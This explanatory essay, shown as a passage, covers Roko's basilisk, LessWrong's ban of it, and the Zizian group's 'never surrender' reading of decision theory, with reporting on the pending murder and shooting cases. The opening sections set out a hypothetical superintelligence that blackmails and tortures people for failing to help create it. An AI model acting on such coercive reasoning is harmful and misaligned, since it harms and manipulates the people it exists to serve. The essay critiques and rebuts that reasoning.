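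The AI might not be able to tell that you would refuse. RationalWiki responds that the AI needs a good model of you in order to punish you. With a good model, it could tell that you ignore threats and that punishing you is pointless. A model too poor to show this is also too poor to count as you. This argument answers the threat from an AI that punishes only to influence people, but it doesn't protect you from one that punishes everybody who failed to help, whether or not the threat ever worked. However, once punishment no longer serves to influence anyone, there is no particular reason to expect it to fall on people who failed to help.

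In the original discussion, Yudkowsky noted that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy. Suppose AI A would torture you for failing to help it, and its rival B would torture you for helping A. If the two are equally likely and equally cruel, fear gives you no reason to help either.

Defenders of the basilisk have replied on LessWrong that Roko's version is a more natural idea than its rivals, so it deserves a higher probability. They have also argued that any AI humans create has an interest in humans creating it, so all such AIs might act together to extort people in the past. Critics answered that which AI seems natural to people who know almost nothing about it has very little to do with which one they will build. They added that the AIs might have directly opposed goals, and that some might care impartially about everybody.

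The critics seem right about this, but their objection doesn't show that the threats cancel exactly. If A were even slightly more likely than B, and the torture bad enough, someone who multiplied probabilities by stakes would still have a reason to obey A. Cooperating with distant civilisations raises the same difficulty, since nobody can say whether the largest effects favour it. The gap in step 3 is therefore the more serious flaw, because it removes the AI's reason to punish people without anyone having to compare the odds of different AIs.

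### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied to the post, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capital letters, he told readers not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only that could give such an AI a motive to follow through. He said he was banning the post so that it would not give people nightmares or give distant superintelligences that motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure that he knew it himself.

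Within four hours he deleted the post and all the discussion below it. In *dont read this post*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2016) quotes the notice he left, where he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case".

Roko deleted all his posts and comments and left the site. When he returned briefly a few months later, he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

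The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators removed later discussions too. One angry user tried to stop them by threatening to email right-wing bloggers for every post they censored, hoping to provoke a harmful regulation that would make a catastrophe slightly more likely, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

The ban made the basilisk famous. For several years RationalWiki was the main source of information about it, and its editors inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong users believed the argument. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* alluded to it and the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Press accounts still get details wrong. For example, *Roko's Basilisk* (Felton, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky a remark about somebody's nightmares that he was quoting from Roko.

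Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and he has called removing the post "a huge mistake". He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero, and said he had never thought otherwise. He said he was shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly published it. He deleted the post because some unknown variant of the idea might work and because reading it could not benefit anyone.

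This explanation fits Yudkowsky's 2010 reply better than the view that he believed Roko. Even then he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do evil things, and he didn't say plainly that Roko's own scenario was wrong. Readers could easily take his anger for agreement, and the ban prevented other users from correcting them. Bensinger thought the strategy was bad whether or not the argument could be repaired. If someone might have repaired it, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and if nobody could, there was no point in continuing the ban.

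### Pascal's wager and implicit religion

In his famous wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they doubt that God exists, because a believer loses little if God does not exist, while someone who refuses to believe loses everything if God does. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish people for believing out of calculation. In 2020, Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and argued that the basilisk fails for the same reason.

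The comparison with Pascal's wager suits the popular version of the basilisk better than Roko's post. Pascal wanted people to accept his conclusion, while Roko wanted the institute to change its plans so that his conclusion would never apply. The AI also demands more than Pascal did, all of a donor's spare income rather than a religious life. And people can respond to the threat by refusing to build the AI, whereas Pascal's doubter cannot affect whether God exists.

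Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in a setting that people regard as secular. She points out that the argument draws on older religious reasoning and that people speak of the singularity, the arrival of superintelligent AI, as a being with intentions. She finds this significant because the community hopes to perfect human rationality and derides religion. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* quotes her saying it is interesting to see an explicitly secular community take up such ideas. The philosopher Isabel Millar, whom Felton quotes, sees a "vengeful Abrahamic nature" in an AI that is kind only to those who deserve it.

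The story resembles religious accounts of judgment after death, in which an all-powerful judge resurrects the dead and torments those who knew their duty and neglected it. The resemblance may help explain why the story spread so far among people with no interest in decision theory. The comparison is less convincing as an account of what LessWrong users believed, because most of them rejected the argument and there is no record of a group that tried to appease the AI. It also does not show that the argument is wrong, since a sound argument can resemble an older one.

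The 2014 LessWrong discussion *xkcd on the AI box experiment* contains evidence for and against the religious reading. One participant asked whether saying "I won't give in because Eliezer says I shouldn't" would be enough protection. Another was grateful for the affair, having idolised Yudkowsky until his handling of it showed that he could make mistakes. Many others made jokes, including a suggestion that the institute raise money by selling plush basilisks.

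### Fear without belief

Few people have endorsed the argument. Bensinger wrote that other LessWrong users promptly rejected it, both as a reason to support work on AI safety and as a reason to oppose it. According to gwern, only a few of them seemed to take it very seriously. One exception is Michael Anissimov, once the institute's advocacy director, who wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously.

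Yet it did frighten some people. Roko reported that one person at the institute had already had terrible nightmares about being punished. Distressed LessWrong readers emailed RationalWiki's editors for help, and some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them. LaSota reportedly came to fear basilisks as well. A claim that the post gave readers nervous breakdowns also appeared on Wikipedia, but a former administrator there found that none of the cited sources supported it, and suspected that it had grown out of the single case of nightmares Roko reported.

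In a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers, 1,606 people answered a question about whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of these, 142 (8.8 per cent) said yes, 189 (11.8 per cent) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4 per cent) said no. People chose whether to take part, so the true proportions could be quite different, and the question covered everything from a moment's unease to lasting distress. Even so, far more people seem to have felt some anxiety than ever defended the argument.

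One reason people fear the basilisk is that a threat so terrible can frighten even someone who barely believes it. When Roko wrote that he wished he had never heard of these ideas, he put the probability of harm at something like one in 500. That is roughly the chance that nine conditions all hold if each has an even chance given the ones before it (1 in 512). A person can therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that the threat is empty and still worry about it, especially if she has trained herself to multiply small probabilities by large stakes. RationalWiki points out that a long and detailed story often feels more convincing even though every added condition makes it less probable.

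The argument is also unusually hard for a frightened person to examine. She could normally calm herself by looking for the mistake, but Yudkowsky had warned that thinking about the blackmailer in detail was the only thing that could make the danger real. Moderators deleted discussions full of counterarguments, so the people who most needed those counterarguments could no longer read them on the site. When Yudkowsky explained in 2014 why he thought the basilisk doesn't work, he said he was leaving out other objections in case somebody found a way around the ones he had given. That may be a sensible way to handle dangerous information, but it is unlikely to reassure anybody already worried.

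Finding the flaw in the basilisk argument does not always end the fear. RationalWiki's advice to worried readers covers objections to the argument, but it also suggests spending time with other people, talking about topics unrelated to LessWrong and, if the anxiety continues, seeing a therapist.

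## The group around Ziz LaSota

LaSota, who devised the case of the emperor and the bear, once wrote about a long period of "suffering from Basilisks". She is now better known for the people around her, whom outsiders call Zizians. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) describes them as a cultlike group linked to six deaths. Two of the dead belonged to the group. The others were a landlord in California, a married couple in Pennsylvania and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Prosecutors have charged several members over these events, but no conviction for any of the deaths has been reported, and LaSota is not charged over any of them.

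LaSota's lawyers told a court that she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Michelle Zajko, one of those friends, says LaSota is not her leader. Police and reporters decided who counts as a member.

### The blog and the break with the rationalists

Much of the public information about the group's early years comes from Mojave, an opponent of the group. Mojave's *The Zizians* warns readers not to join, calls LaSota a master manipulator and addresses AI researchers in particular. The document is undated, but it covers the 2019 protest and none of the killings, so Mojave probably wrote it before they happened. If so, the violence did not influence its account of the group's beliefs, though Mojave's hostility may have.

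LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on the risks of AI. Her blog, Sinceriously, began with advice on motivation and habits and gradually turned to her ethical and social theories. Her best-known project was Rationalist Fleet, a plan for people to live on boats so they could avoid the area's high rents, have more time to study and stay close to the rationalist community. By her own account, the project went badly.

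Her posts grew more bitter. The latest ones accused two organisations of sexual and financial crimes: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Mojave reports the accusations without discussing the evidence for them. LaSota's circle also thought these organisations were wasting time on the question of what humans value because they were too cowardly to accept the obvious answer and stop eating animals.

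In 2019, LaSota and four others, wearing masks and black robes, occupied the venue of a CFAR alumni reunion at Camp Meeker, in northern California. Police turned away arriving attendees. They brought a SWAT team and a helicopter because, Mojave writes, they were following their procedure for a mass shooting. Witnesses described the protesters screaming at the officers around them. None of the five had a weapon. Police arrested four and released the fifth without charges.

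LaSota faced a felony conspiracy charge after the protest. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report from February 2026, authorities allege that she faked her death to escape the California charges. Fenton dates the faked death to 2022.

### Never surrendering

Mojave traces the group's rule of conduct to functional decision theory (FDT). On this account, Zizians think it is never right to surrender, because a strategy of giving in to coercion invites it, while being willing to fight bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting. The group's phrases for this include "nosell" and "collapse the timeline".

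LaSota's own writing makes the argument without quite stating the general rule. In her bear and election cases, the other side predicts what you will do and acts on that prediction. Mojave's wording of the rule covers every opponent, and LaSota might not accept it as a summary of her views.

FDT does not support the general rule. It recommends paying a blackmailer if refusing would not deter enough of his threats, and the same calculation applies to surrendering to the police. Suppose that surrendering means a month in jail, while fighting carries a one in ten chance of dying and losing 40 years of life. Fighting then loses you 48 months on average. Being someone who fights is the better policy only if it makes the police less than 1/48 (about 2 per cent) as likely to confront you as they would otherwise be.

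Police officers rarely leave someone alone because they learn that she will fight. They are more likely to send reinforcements. At Camp Meeker they came in force because of how the protesters looked, and a private resolve to resist could not have kept them away.

The rule guarantees only one of the five conditions, follow-through. Recognition is missing if the officer cannot tell who would fight, and dependence is missing if he would act the same way whatever he expected. A fight with the police also brings no mutual gain. Concern for distant outcomes matters if the person who fights is likely to die, because any benefit then goes to people elsewhere whose opponents backed down.

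Mojave concedes that the reasoning can often be valid, but objects that the group applies it without asking whether its members have the power to make a fight damaging enough to deter the other side. If they don't, refusing to surrender leads to jail or death. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would make the same criticism, because fear of a damaging fight is an ordinary causal deterrent.

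Mojave thinks the doctrine probably helps explain why the protesters screamed at the police, but admits that their motives are a matter of speculation.

### Good people, nongood people and two selves

The doctrine was one part of a much larger set of beliefs. LaSota distinguished a person's "core", which chooses a strategy, from their "structure", the identity and skills that follow from that choice. She held that only the core matters morally, and that everybody has two cores, one in each hemisphere of the brain, each a full person. Members named each of their hemispheres, and LaSota taught that the two could differ in gender.

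She also divided cores into "good" and "nongood". In her account, a nongood core has full agency only when its own survival or its offspring are at stake. In a good core, the filter that imposes this limit is broken, so the core is free to act for others. People can't change which kind they have. Mojave says that about 95 per cent of people have no good core, 5 per cent have one ("single good") and 0.25 per cent have two ("double good"). These figures don't fit together. If each core had an independent 5 per cent chance of being good, 0.25 per cent of people would indeed be double good, but 9.5 per cent would be single good, not 5 per cent.

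LaSota regarded herself as double good and, Mojave says, told almost every recruit that they were single good. Mojave sees this as a way to establish moral superiority over them, since only the double good could be full altruists and LaSota judged who was double good.

These categories also seem to narrow the uses of acausal reasoning. Hofstadter's argument leads to cooperation when a player thinks the others reason as she does. Someone who believes most people are permanently incapable of acting for others has less reason to expect cooperation from them, so deterrence becomes the more natural use of the theory. This is an inference from the doctrine as Mojave describes it, and LaSota may not have drawn it.

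The group took its ethics from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, which holds that the right act produces the most happiness and the least suffering. Bentham expected people's moral concern to widen over time. LaSota's circle concluded that an honest humanity would become strictly vegan, and that moral arguments which ignore this are only struggles for power. New members usually had to become vegan to stay. According to Mojave, the group saw support for liberal society as complicity in mass crime and wanted to replace it with a vegan order.

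Mojave also says that LaSota gave animals and insects roughly the same moral worth as humans, but the passage offered as evidence is more tentative. LaSota describes killing four ants in a bathtub so she could shower before work. She said she didn't know whether ants have feelings, but she thought about the act as if they might be people. She went ahead because she believed that smelling bad at work would do more harm, given what she thought her work could mean for the world.

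The group's vision of the future included punishment. A pamphlet for the Camp Meeker protest included the line "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". Mojave interprets those who would build hell as people who want to create superintelligent AI without being vegan, because an AI that served human values might keep other animals in terrible conditions. Mojave adds that LaSota supported "Nuremberg Trials" for meat-eaters after the arrival of superintelligence, but did not write about this publicly.

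Such trials would resemble Roko's basilisk if their purpose was deterrence, but retribution would not require any decision theory. The pamphlet's language is consistent with either purpose.

### The landlord in Vallejo

The first of the six deaths was in 2022 in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco, when Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, died during an attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind. Lind survived, and prosecutors charged two other members, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack. Lind died in a second attack in January 2025, days before the shooting in Vermont, and prosecutors charged another member, Maximilian Snyder, with killing him.

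In February 2026, all three were in jail awaiting trial, and WHYY reported that the trial of Dao and Leatham had already been postponed several times. Dao's lawyer said that his client was not guilty and that the court had suspended proceedings to consider whether Dao was competent to stand trial. Lawyers for Leatham and Snyder declined to comment or did not reply.

### The deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko

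Richard Zajko, 72, and Rita Zajko, 69, were shot in the head at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, on 31 December 2022, the 30th birthday of their only child, Michelle. She had done research in bioinformatics and had met some of LaSota's circle while interning at NASA in California. In 2021 she moved to rural Vermont, where she lived with other members of the group and became close to LaSota.

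Police soon called Michelle Zajko a person of interest, but more than three years passed before anyone faced a murder charge. In June 2026 Tanner Rouse, the district attorney of Delaware County, charged her with first-degree murder, conspiracy and burglary. The evidence in the police affidavit, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Delco woman tied to the Zizians extremist group* (2026) describes it, is circumstantial but substantial:

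- A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded somebody shouting "Mom!" shortly before the time when police think the killer fired.
- Zajko owned a gun of the same calibre as the murder weapon and of a similar model.
- She showed investigators one kind of ammunition at her home in Vermont. When they searched it later, they found another kind, which matched the cartridges from the murder scene.
- She had used some trees behind that home for target practice. In late 2025, examiners concluded that the gun that killed her parents had also fired casings found there.
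- A list of mistakes on her phone included leaving the shell casings at the scene.

Law&Crime's *Mother trying to 'bury the hatchet' with her daughter killed* reports that the list also included regrets about keeping the ammunition and not sending fake messages from phones left behind in Vermont. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zajko told police days after the killings that she had not spoken to her parents for at least ten months. Investigators later found recent text messages between them.

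If the examiners are right, the casings connect the murder weapon to Zajko's home, and the list suggests that whoever wrote it had helped to plan the crime, but neither shows who fired. Rouse himself has said that there is no "smoking gun". The Inquirer reports that he accused Zajko of shooting the couple. He was more cautious in remarks quoted in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026), saying that if Zajko hadn't pulled the trigger, she was aligned with those who did.

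Rouse is certain she did not act alone, but said he did not know who her co-conspirators were. According to the affidavit, investigators believe LaSota and Daniel Blank, another member, travelled to Chester Heights with her that day, and that all three left their phones in Vermont to avoid being tracked. Neither LaSota nor Blank faces a charge over the killings.

The motive is unclear. Zajko had complained to her father by text that her mother insulted her way of life, and she had written online about quarrels over religion and veganism. Nine hours before the killings, her mother sent her birthday wishes and an apology. Unnamed sources told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Zajko may have expected to inherit an estate worth several million dollars, and a person close to her said she had asked a lawyer how to access it.

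"I did not murder my parents," Zajko wrote from jail in a 20-page statement covered in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025). She also denied any other crime and accused the press of printing speculation as fact. Her aunt recalls Zajko saying at the funeral that she knew who the killer was but would not name them. In a later court filing, Zajko suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. When Rouse announced the charges, Zajko was still in jail in Maryland, and officials had not yet begun formal talks about bringing her to Pennsylvania.

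The investigation led to LaSota's second criminal case. In January 2023, when Zajko returned to Pennsylvania for the funeral, state troopers briefly detained her and Blank at a hotel. LaSota, who was also staying there, refused to answer questions, and the police charged her with obstructing the investigation and disorderly conduct. She spent months in custody, was released on bail and stopped coming to court.

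### The shooting in Vermont

On 20 January 2025, David Maland, a 44-year-old Border Patrol agent, stopped a car on Interstate 91 in Coventry, Vermont. Teresa Youngblut was driving, and Felix Bauckholt, also known as Ophelia, was the passenger. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut opened fire on Maland. Another agent wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt. Maland also died.

Youngblut, who is from Seattle and was 22 in July 2026, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Prosecutors have given notice that they will seek the death penalty if a jury convicts her.

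Her lawyer, Steven Barth, disputes the official account of how the stop came about. *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) describes a July 2026 filing based on evidence the prosecution had handed over. Law enforcement had been watching Youngblut and Bauckholt since 14 January. According to the charging documents, a hotel worker in Lyndonville had reported concerns about the pair's black tactical-style clothing and protective equipment. Barth wrote that officers tracked their car to a Walmart car park, where a federal agent ordered Maland to make a "pretextual traffic stop" as soon as it left. In such a stop, officers give one reason for pulling a driver over when their real purpose is to investigate something else.

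If Barth is right, the authorities have given the wrong reason for the stop, which could affect how far a jury trusts the officers' evidence. That alone would not show who fired first or justify shooting an agent. Barth wrote that the defence was still investigating whether the officers' accounts were true and consistent.

He also fears that evidence will disappear. *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) describes a 16-page motion in which he said that the defence had received only limited material after 18 months. He was especially worried about officers' private phones, because the officers could delete their contents. *Dispute over evidence preservation heats up in border agent's killing* (Keays, 2026) reports that by the end of July the two sides were arguing over both personal and government phones, including some that officers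 had used in the investigation before the stop.

The case is still in pretrial. The judge, Christina Reiss, held a hearing on 28 September 2026, the first in a little over a year. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that she was no longer willing to leave the exchange of evidence unsupervised. She told the lawyers to agree on a timetable for pretrial motions or she would set one herself, and scheduled the next hearing for 23 November.

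Zajko faces a federal charge of lying to a Vermont gun dealer, and prosecutors accuse her of supplying guns used in the shootout. As of February 2026, the court file contained only the original complaint. Zajko maintains that Youngblut is innocent and that the authorities arrested Zajko and her friends to stop them from proving it. In a court filing, she accused the government of murdering Bauckholt and framing Youngblut.

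### The Maryland cases

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank on 16 February 2025 near Frostburg, in western Maryland. The three had been living in box trucks on land owned by James Broadwater, who testified that LaSota and Zajko had asked to stay and that he gave them until the next morning to leave. After talking to his wife, he called the state police.

Brandon Jeffries, the trooper who responded, knew of an Associated Press article about the six deaths, published the day before. He testified that the article and the group's tactical gear, including ammunition on their belts, had made him more suspicious. According to Jeffries, LaSota told him that the three were willing to leave, but none of them would say who they were. Their offer to leave does not fit a rule against giving way, although their refusal to identify themselves does.

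The state charges against all three include trespassing, hindering a police officer, gun offences, and possessing LSD with intent to deliver. Zajko is also charged with resisting arrest. All three pleaded not guilty and asked for a joint jury trial, according to the newspaper group CNHI. At a hearing in July 2025, Zajko said that she had never sold a drug in her life and that she and her friends were "being held captive", according to the Vermont news site VTDigger (2025).

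Prosecutors had added the LSD charges in a new indictment the month before. Zajko's lawyer, George McKinley, suggested to CBS News that prosecutors might be delaying the trial to "put something together in another jurisdiction". Pennsylvania charged Zajko with murder less than a year later. That doesn't prove McKinley right, since the defence caused some of the delay. The court moved the trial from February 2026 to June after Zajko dismissed her lawyer, briefly represented herself and hired a new one. It later moved the trial to October, and no verdict had been reported by early December.

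Blank has tried to separate himself from the other two. His lawyer argued that the court should not hold him "because of the company in which he was arrested". Scolforo and Whittle (2026) report in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* that he left jail on 20 February 2026 after posting $15,000, on condition that he live alone and wear a GPS tracker. However, the Philadelphia Inquirer described him as in custody that June.

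LaSota faces a separate federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive from justice. The indictment lists a .50 calibre rifle with a scope, a 9mm handgun and more than 470 rounds of ammunition. The charge depends on her earlier cases in California and Pennsylvania, where she missed hearings and judges issued warrants for her arrest. The Banner reported that at her first appearance in federal court she refused to stand, pleaded not guilty and called the case part of a "genocide" against transgender people.

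She then asked the judge, James Bredar, to dismiss the charge, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to bear arms, at least when applied to someone who fled only from non-violent and mostly minor charges. Bredar refused in March 2026, holding that Congress may temporarily disarm fugitives as a class without determining whether each one is dangerous. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Zizians and the Second Amendment* (2026) reprints his opinion at length. The ruling did not address whether LaSota broke the law.

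The same month, Bredar ordered a psychiatric evaluation of whether LaSota was competent to stand trial. Her lawyer, Gary Proctor, had requested it over her objections. He told the court that at an earlier hearing she had called the judge the leader of an "organized crime ring" and given her age as "Timeless". The stated age may have been an allusion to timeless decision theory, though LaSota did not explain it. Fenton reports that Bredar asked whether this was illness or a rational person's defiant decision to disrupt the proceedings. LaSota told the judge that Proctor had a conflict of interest and that she wanted to represent herself. On 12 November 2026, Fenton reported that she would represent herself.

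## Whether decision theory led to the violence

No trial has yet examined why people in LaSota's circle might have turned to violence. The explanations so far come from people who knew members of the group and from strangers who have read LaSota's blog. Some blame a doctrine of never yielding. Others think members misused decision theory, or used it to excuse what they already wanted to do. Still others put more weight on isolation, moral certainty, mental distress and legal trouble.

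### Evidence that the doctrine mattered

Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay from August 2025, makes the strongest claim for the doctrine. Brennan is a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with unusual groups in or near the community. These groups included LaSota's circle, a research organisation called Leverage Research that drifted into the occult, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan writes that LaSota's followers stabbed their landlord and got into a shootout with officers because they believed an obscure decision theory that told them always to escalate when threatened. (Brennan treats these accusations as fact, though the defendants who have entered pleas deny them.)

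Brennan takes the belief seriously as a cause for two reasons. Members argued for their version of decision theory coherently and sincerely, years before anyone mentioned weapons. Also, some of the people accused of violence had little contact with anyone who could have pressured them. Brennan's main example is Maximilian Snyder, who seems to have known LaSota mostly through her blog before police arrested him over Curtis Lind's death.

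Snyder's case is weaker evidence than it looks that decision theory led to the violence. Brennan also notes that Lind was the primary witness against several members of the group. If Snyder did kill Lind, he may have wanted to stop him from testifying, and a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could have had the same motive.

Brennan admits that anything they say about LaSota's group is speculative, because there are no former members to interview. People who left Leverage Research or Black Lotus can describe how beliefs affected those groups, but they can't say what LaSota's friends were thinking.

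In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of the killings, one commenter complained that news articles left out LaSota's decision theory. According to the commenter, when police came to her flat she closed her eyes, did not respond, and let them carry her out. The commenter thought a shootout with police probably came from the same reasoning, that police will be less keen to attempt an arrest if it means getting shot. But protesters often go limp when police remove them because they don't want to fight. The story suggests that LaSota would accept some hardship to avoid cooperating, but not that she would be willing to shoot someone.

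The same commenter had known a blogger who later corresponded with LaSota and died by suicide. The blogger already took timeless decision theory more seriously than perhaps anyone else the commenter had talked to in depth, and once argued that theft could be justified where the theory favoured it. The commenter described the memory of that remark as hazy and did not think the blogger had stolen anything. If the commenter remembers correctly, some of the people around LaSota were living by decision theory before they met her.

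The doctrine explains some of the events much better than others. The Vermont shooting fits it fairly well, if the prosecutors' account is true, because a traffic stop is a demand to submit. The killing of Michelle Zajko's parents fits poorly, since nobody has reported that they threatened her, and her mother had sent an apology that day. The arrests in Maryland also fit poorly, since the reported charges there include no shooting.

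### A demand for proof

The LessWrong critic of functional decision theory (FDT) who replaced the blackmailer's secret with a lethal curse also claims that the theory has led several gifted people to kill themselves or get themselves killed. Under FDT, a person chooses a policy for every place where her reasoning runs. On the critic's account, this leads her to stop thinking of herself as one human being in one situation and to imagine herself as a single agent spread across many worlds. Her own death then seems a small loss to the larger agent. Everything she does also seems to matter enormously, which makes the belief hard to give up.

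Readers asked for evidence. One wrote that without more detail, many people would doubt that FDT, rather than other influences such as heavy drug use, was to blame for the deaths. The critic replied that no one could be certain that FDT was the only cause, or even a cause, but that the same pattern had appeared in people with no common instigator. The critic had read essays and suicide notes by some of those who died, and had found it distressing to work through their reasoning. The critic did not want to publish names and offered to send documents privately.

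This testimony comes from someone who seems to have looked closely at the cases, but nobody else can check it. Suicide notes can show what a person was thinking about near the end of her life, but not whether she would have lived if she had never read about decision theory, because someone in despair may express it in whatever ideas she knows best.

Another reader pointed out that FDT does not require other worlds to exist, since they can serve as shorthand for conditional probabilities. The belief that one can't really die is a separate metaphysical claim that FDT doesn't imply. The critic partly accepted this kind of reply, agreeing that people get stuck in game theory puzzles and start acting as if perfect predictors were common in real life.

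### Whom resistance deters

Refusing to yield deters only people who choose their targets by predicting who will refuse. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 5 per cent chance that police will try to arrest them this year, whether or not they would resist, so police will make about 50 attempts. As in the earlier comparison, surrendering means a month in jail, and fighting means a one in ten chance of dying and losing 40 years of life.

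The police make 50 arrest attempts whether all 1,000 people would surrender or all would fight, so readiness to fight doesn't prevent any of them. If all would surrender, they spend a total of 50 months in jail. If all would fight, about five of them die, losing a total of 200 years of life, and officers and bystanders may die as well.

If being ready to fight lowered the chance of an attempted arrest from 5 to 4 per cent, the police would make 40 attempts for every 1,000 people, and four people would die. By the earlier threshold of 1/48, fighting would become the better policy only if the chance fell to about 0.1 per cent, or one attempt for every 1,000 people. If each fight is also as likely to kill an officer as to kill the person resisting, and an officer's life counts equally, the chance would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent.

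Preparing for a fight may make an arrest more likely. In Vermont, a hotel worker reported Youngblut and Bauckholt because they wore tactical-style clothing. Nothing in the defence filing that Keays describes suggests that officers chose them after predicting whether they would submit. If looking ready for a fight doubled the chance of an attempted arrest to 10 per cent, those 1,000 people would face 100 attempts, and ten would die.

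Someone who accepts FDT can reach the same conclusion. A LessWrong commenter argued that if you would never pay a blackmailer and get a demand anyway, the blackmailer's decision probably never depended on yours. A victim still needs separate evidence of this before she can safely pay. With police, that evidence is easy to find, because they arrest people who come quietly as well as people who fight.

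Mojave's objection about unequal power is separate from the problem of prediction. Officers might foresee a fight perfectly and still come, in greater numbers and better armed. To deter the police, a person must make the arrest do them more harm than good. Suppose that a police force loses 1 unit from a peaceful arrest and 10 from a violent one, and gains 100 from enforcing the law. The force will attempt both. It also has a reason not to yield, since if it dropped every case in which a suspect was ready to shoot, more suspects would get ready to shoot. Anyone who believes in never surrendering should expect her opponents to find the same argument persuasive, and the weaker side then loses the fight.

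Resistance can work against a stronger opponent. Even a rich and powerful blackmailer who wants $1,000 may leave alone a victim who can cost her $2,000. People mostly leave wasps alone for a similar reason, though they will destroy a nest that is too close to their home. One defender of FDT argued that someone who would do anything to avoid death is even easier to exploit than someone who would sometimes die rather than give in. That may be true, and it is a reason to have some limits, but it doesn't show that a traffic stop should be one of them.

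### Misuse or excuse

If resisting arrest doesn't follow from FDT, members may have misapplied the theory. One reader made this argument to the critic who blamed FDT for deaths, attributing the tragedies to powerful ideas reaching people who were already unstable. Another suggested that FDT's strange results in puzzles make it feel like magic, so people forget ordinary steps such as assigning probabilities to outcomes. A person who had estimated the chance that an officer was predicting her behavior would have had trouble using FDT to justify a gunfight.

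This argument defends FDT as philosophy, but it doesn't show that the theory had no effect. People can still act on a bad inference from FDT if they think it is a good one. The critic worries that people tend to make this particular mistake, which may make even a correct theory dangerous.

LessWrong's 2013 survey gives some evidence that agreeing with theories like functional decision theory (FDT) isn't enough to make people violent. More than 1,000 respondents chose one box in Newcomb's problem, as FDT recommends. If agreement were enough, there should be far more than one notorious group. However, few of these respondents can have studied FDT's forerunner closely, and followers of evidential decision theory would give the same answer. The rule of never surrendering is also much rarer than one-boxing, so the survey isn't evidence against that rule as a cause.

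Others suspect that the theory was only an excuse. Brennan notes that academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs this way and attribute the real control to threats, lack of sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees, however, insisted that the beliefs were the core of the problem in their groups. Their firsthand experience gives this view some weight, but people who once sincerely held a set of beliefs may also prefer to think that ideas led them astray, rather than loneliness or fear.

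Members argued for their theory long before the violence, so they probably did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. They could still have adopted it because it suited them, since an argument against surrender appeals to people who already hate backing down or want revenge. People also refuse to yield for reasons unrelated to FDT, such as fear of looking weak.

An excuse can contribute to violence too. Suppose someone is angry enough to attack an enemy but holds back because she thinks it would be wrong. An argument that retaliation prevents future harm might persuade her that the attack is justified. Anger would be her motive, but she might not have acted without the argument.

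### Isolation, grandiosity and the law

Brennan's interviews also contain much evidence about the members' circumstances. Several people said the main sign that someone had joined LaSota's circle was that she disappeared from the internet for a few months and then turned up in a news article as wanted for murder. People usually judge whether a belief is reasonable partly by how others react to it, so a belief can seem more reasonable when everyone around them already shares it.

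Members of the groups Brennan studied were often vulnerable. Some were mentally ill, had survived abuse, or could barely afford housing. Transgender people were especially likely to join because many had lost their families' support and needed somewhere to feel safe. Brennan thinks vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, citing Mike Blume, who was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist household. Blume believed as sincerely as the members of those groups that the future depended on his work. His housemates helped him learn to program, and he now has an ordinary job and donates to charity.

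An interviewee who knew LaSota's circle said that a sense of cosmic importance could distort people's judgement. If people believe every act affects the fate of the world, small things seem as important as huge ones, and they treat a gunfight with police the same way as an argument about who washed the dishes. This might explain how somebody could escalate a minor confrontation without doing any calculation.

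Moral absolutism could have removed another restraint. FDT does not specify how much a police officer's life is worth. In the arrest example, the argument against fighting gets stronger the more weight a person gives to the officers' lives. Someone who thinks most people take part in mass murder by eating meat may give those lives very little weight.

Others attribute the violence to the group's legal trouble rather than to decision theory. By early 2025, LaSota had missed court dates in two states, and other members were in jail in California. A person with a warrant out for her arrest has much more to fear from a routine stop than most people, whatever she thinks about decision theory. But refusing to cooperate may also bring new charges and more encounters with the police, so a doctrine of never yielding could have caused some of the legal trouble.

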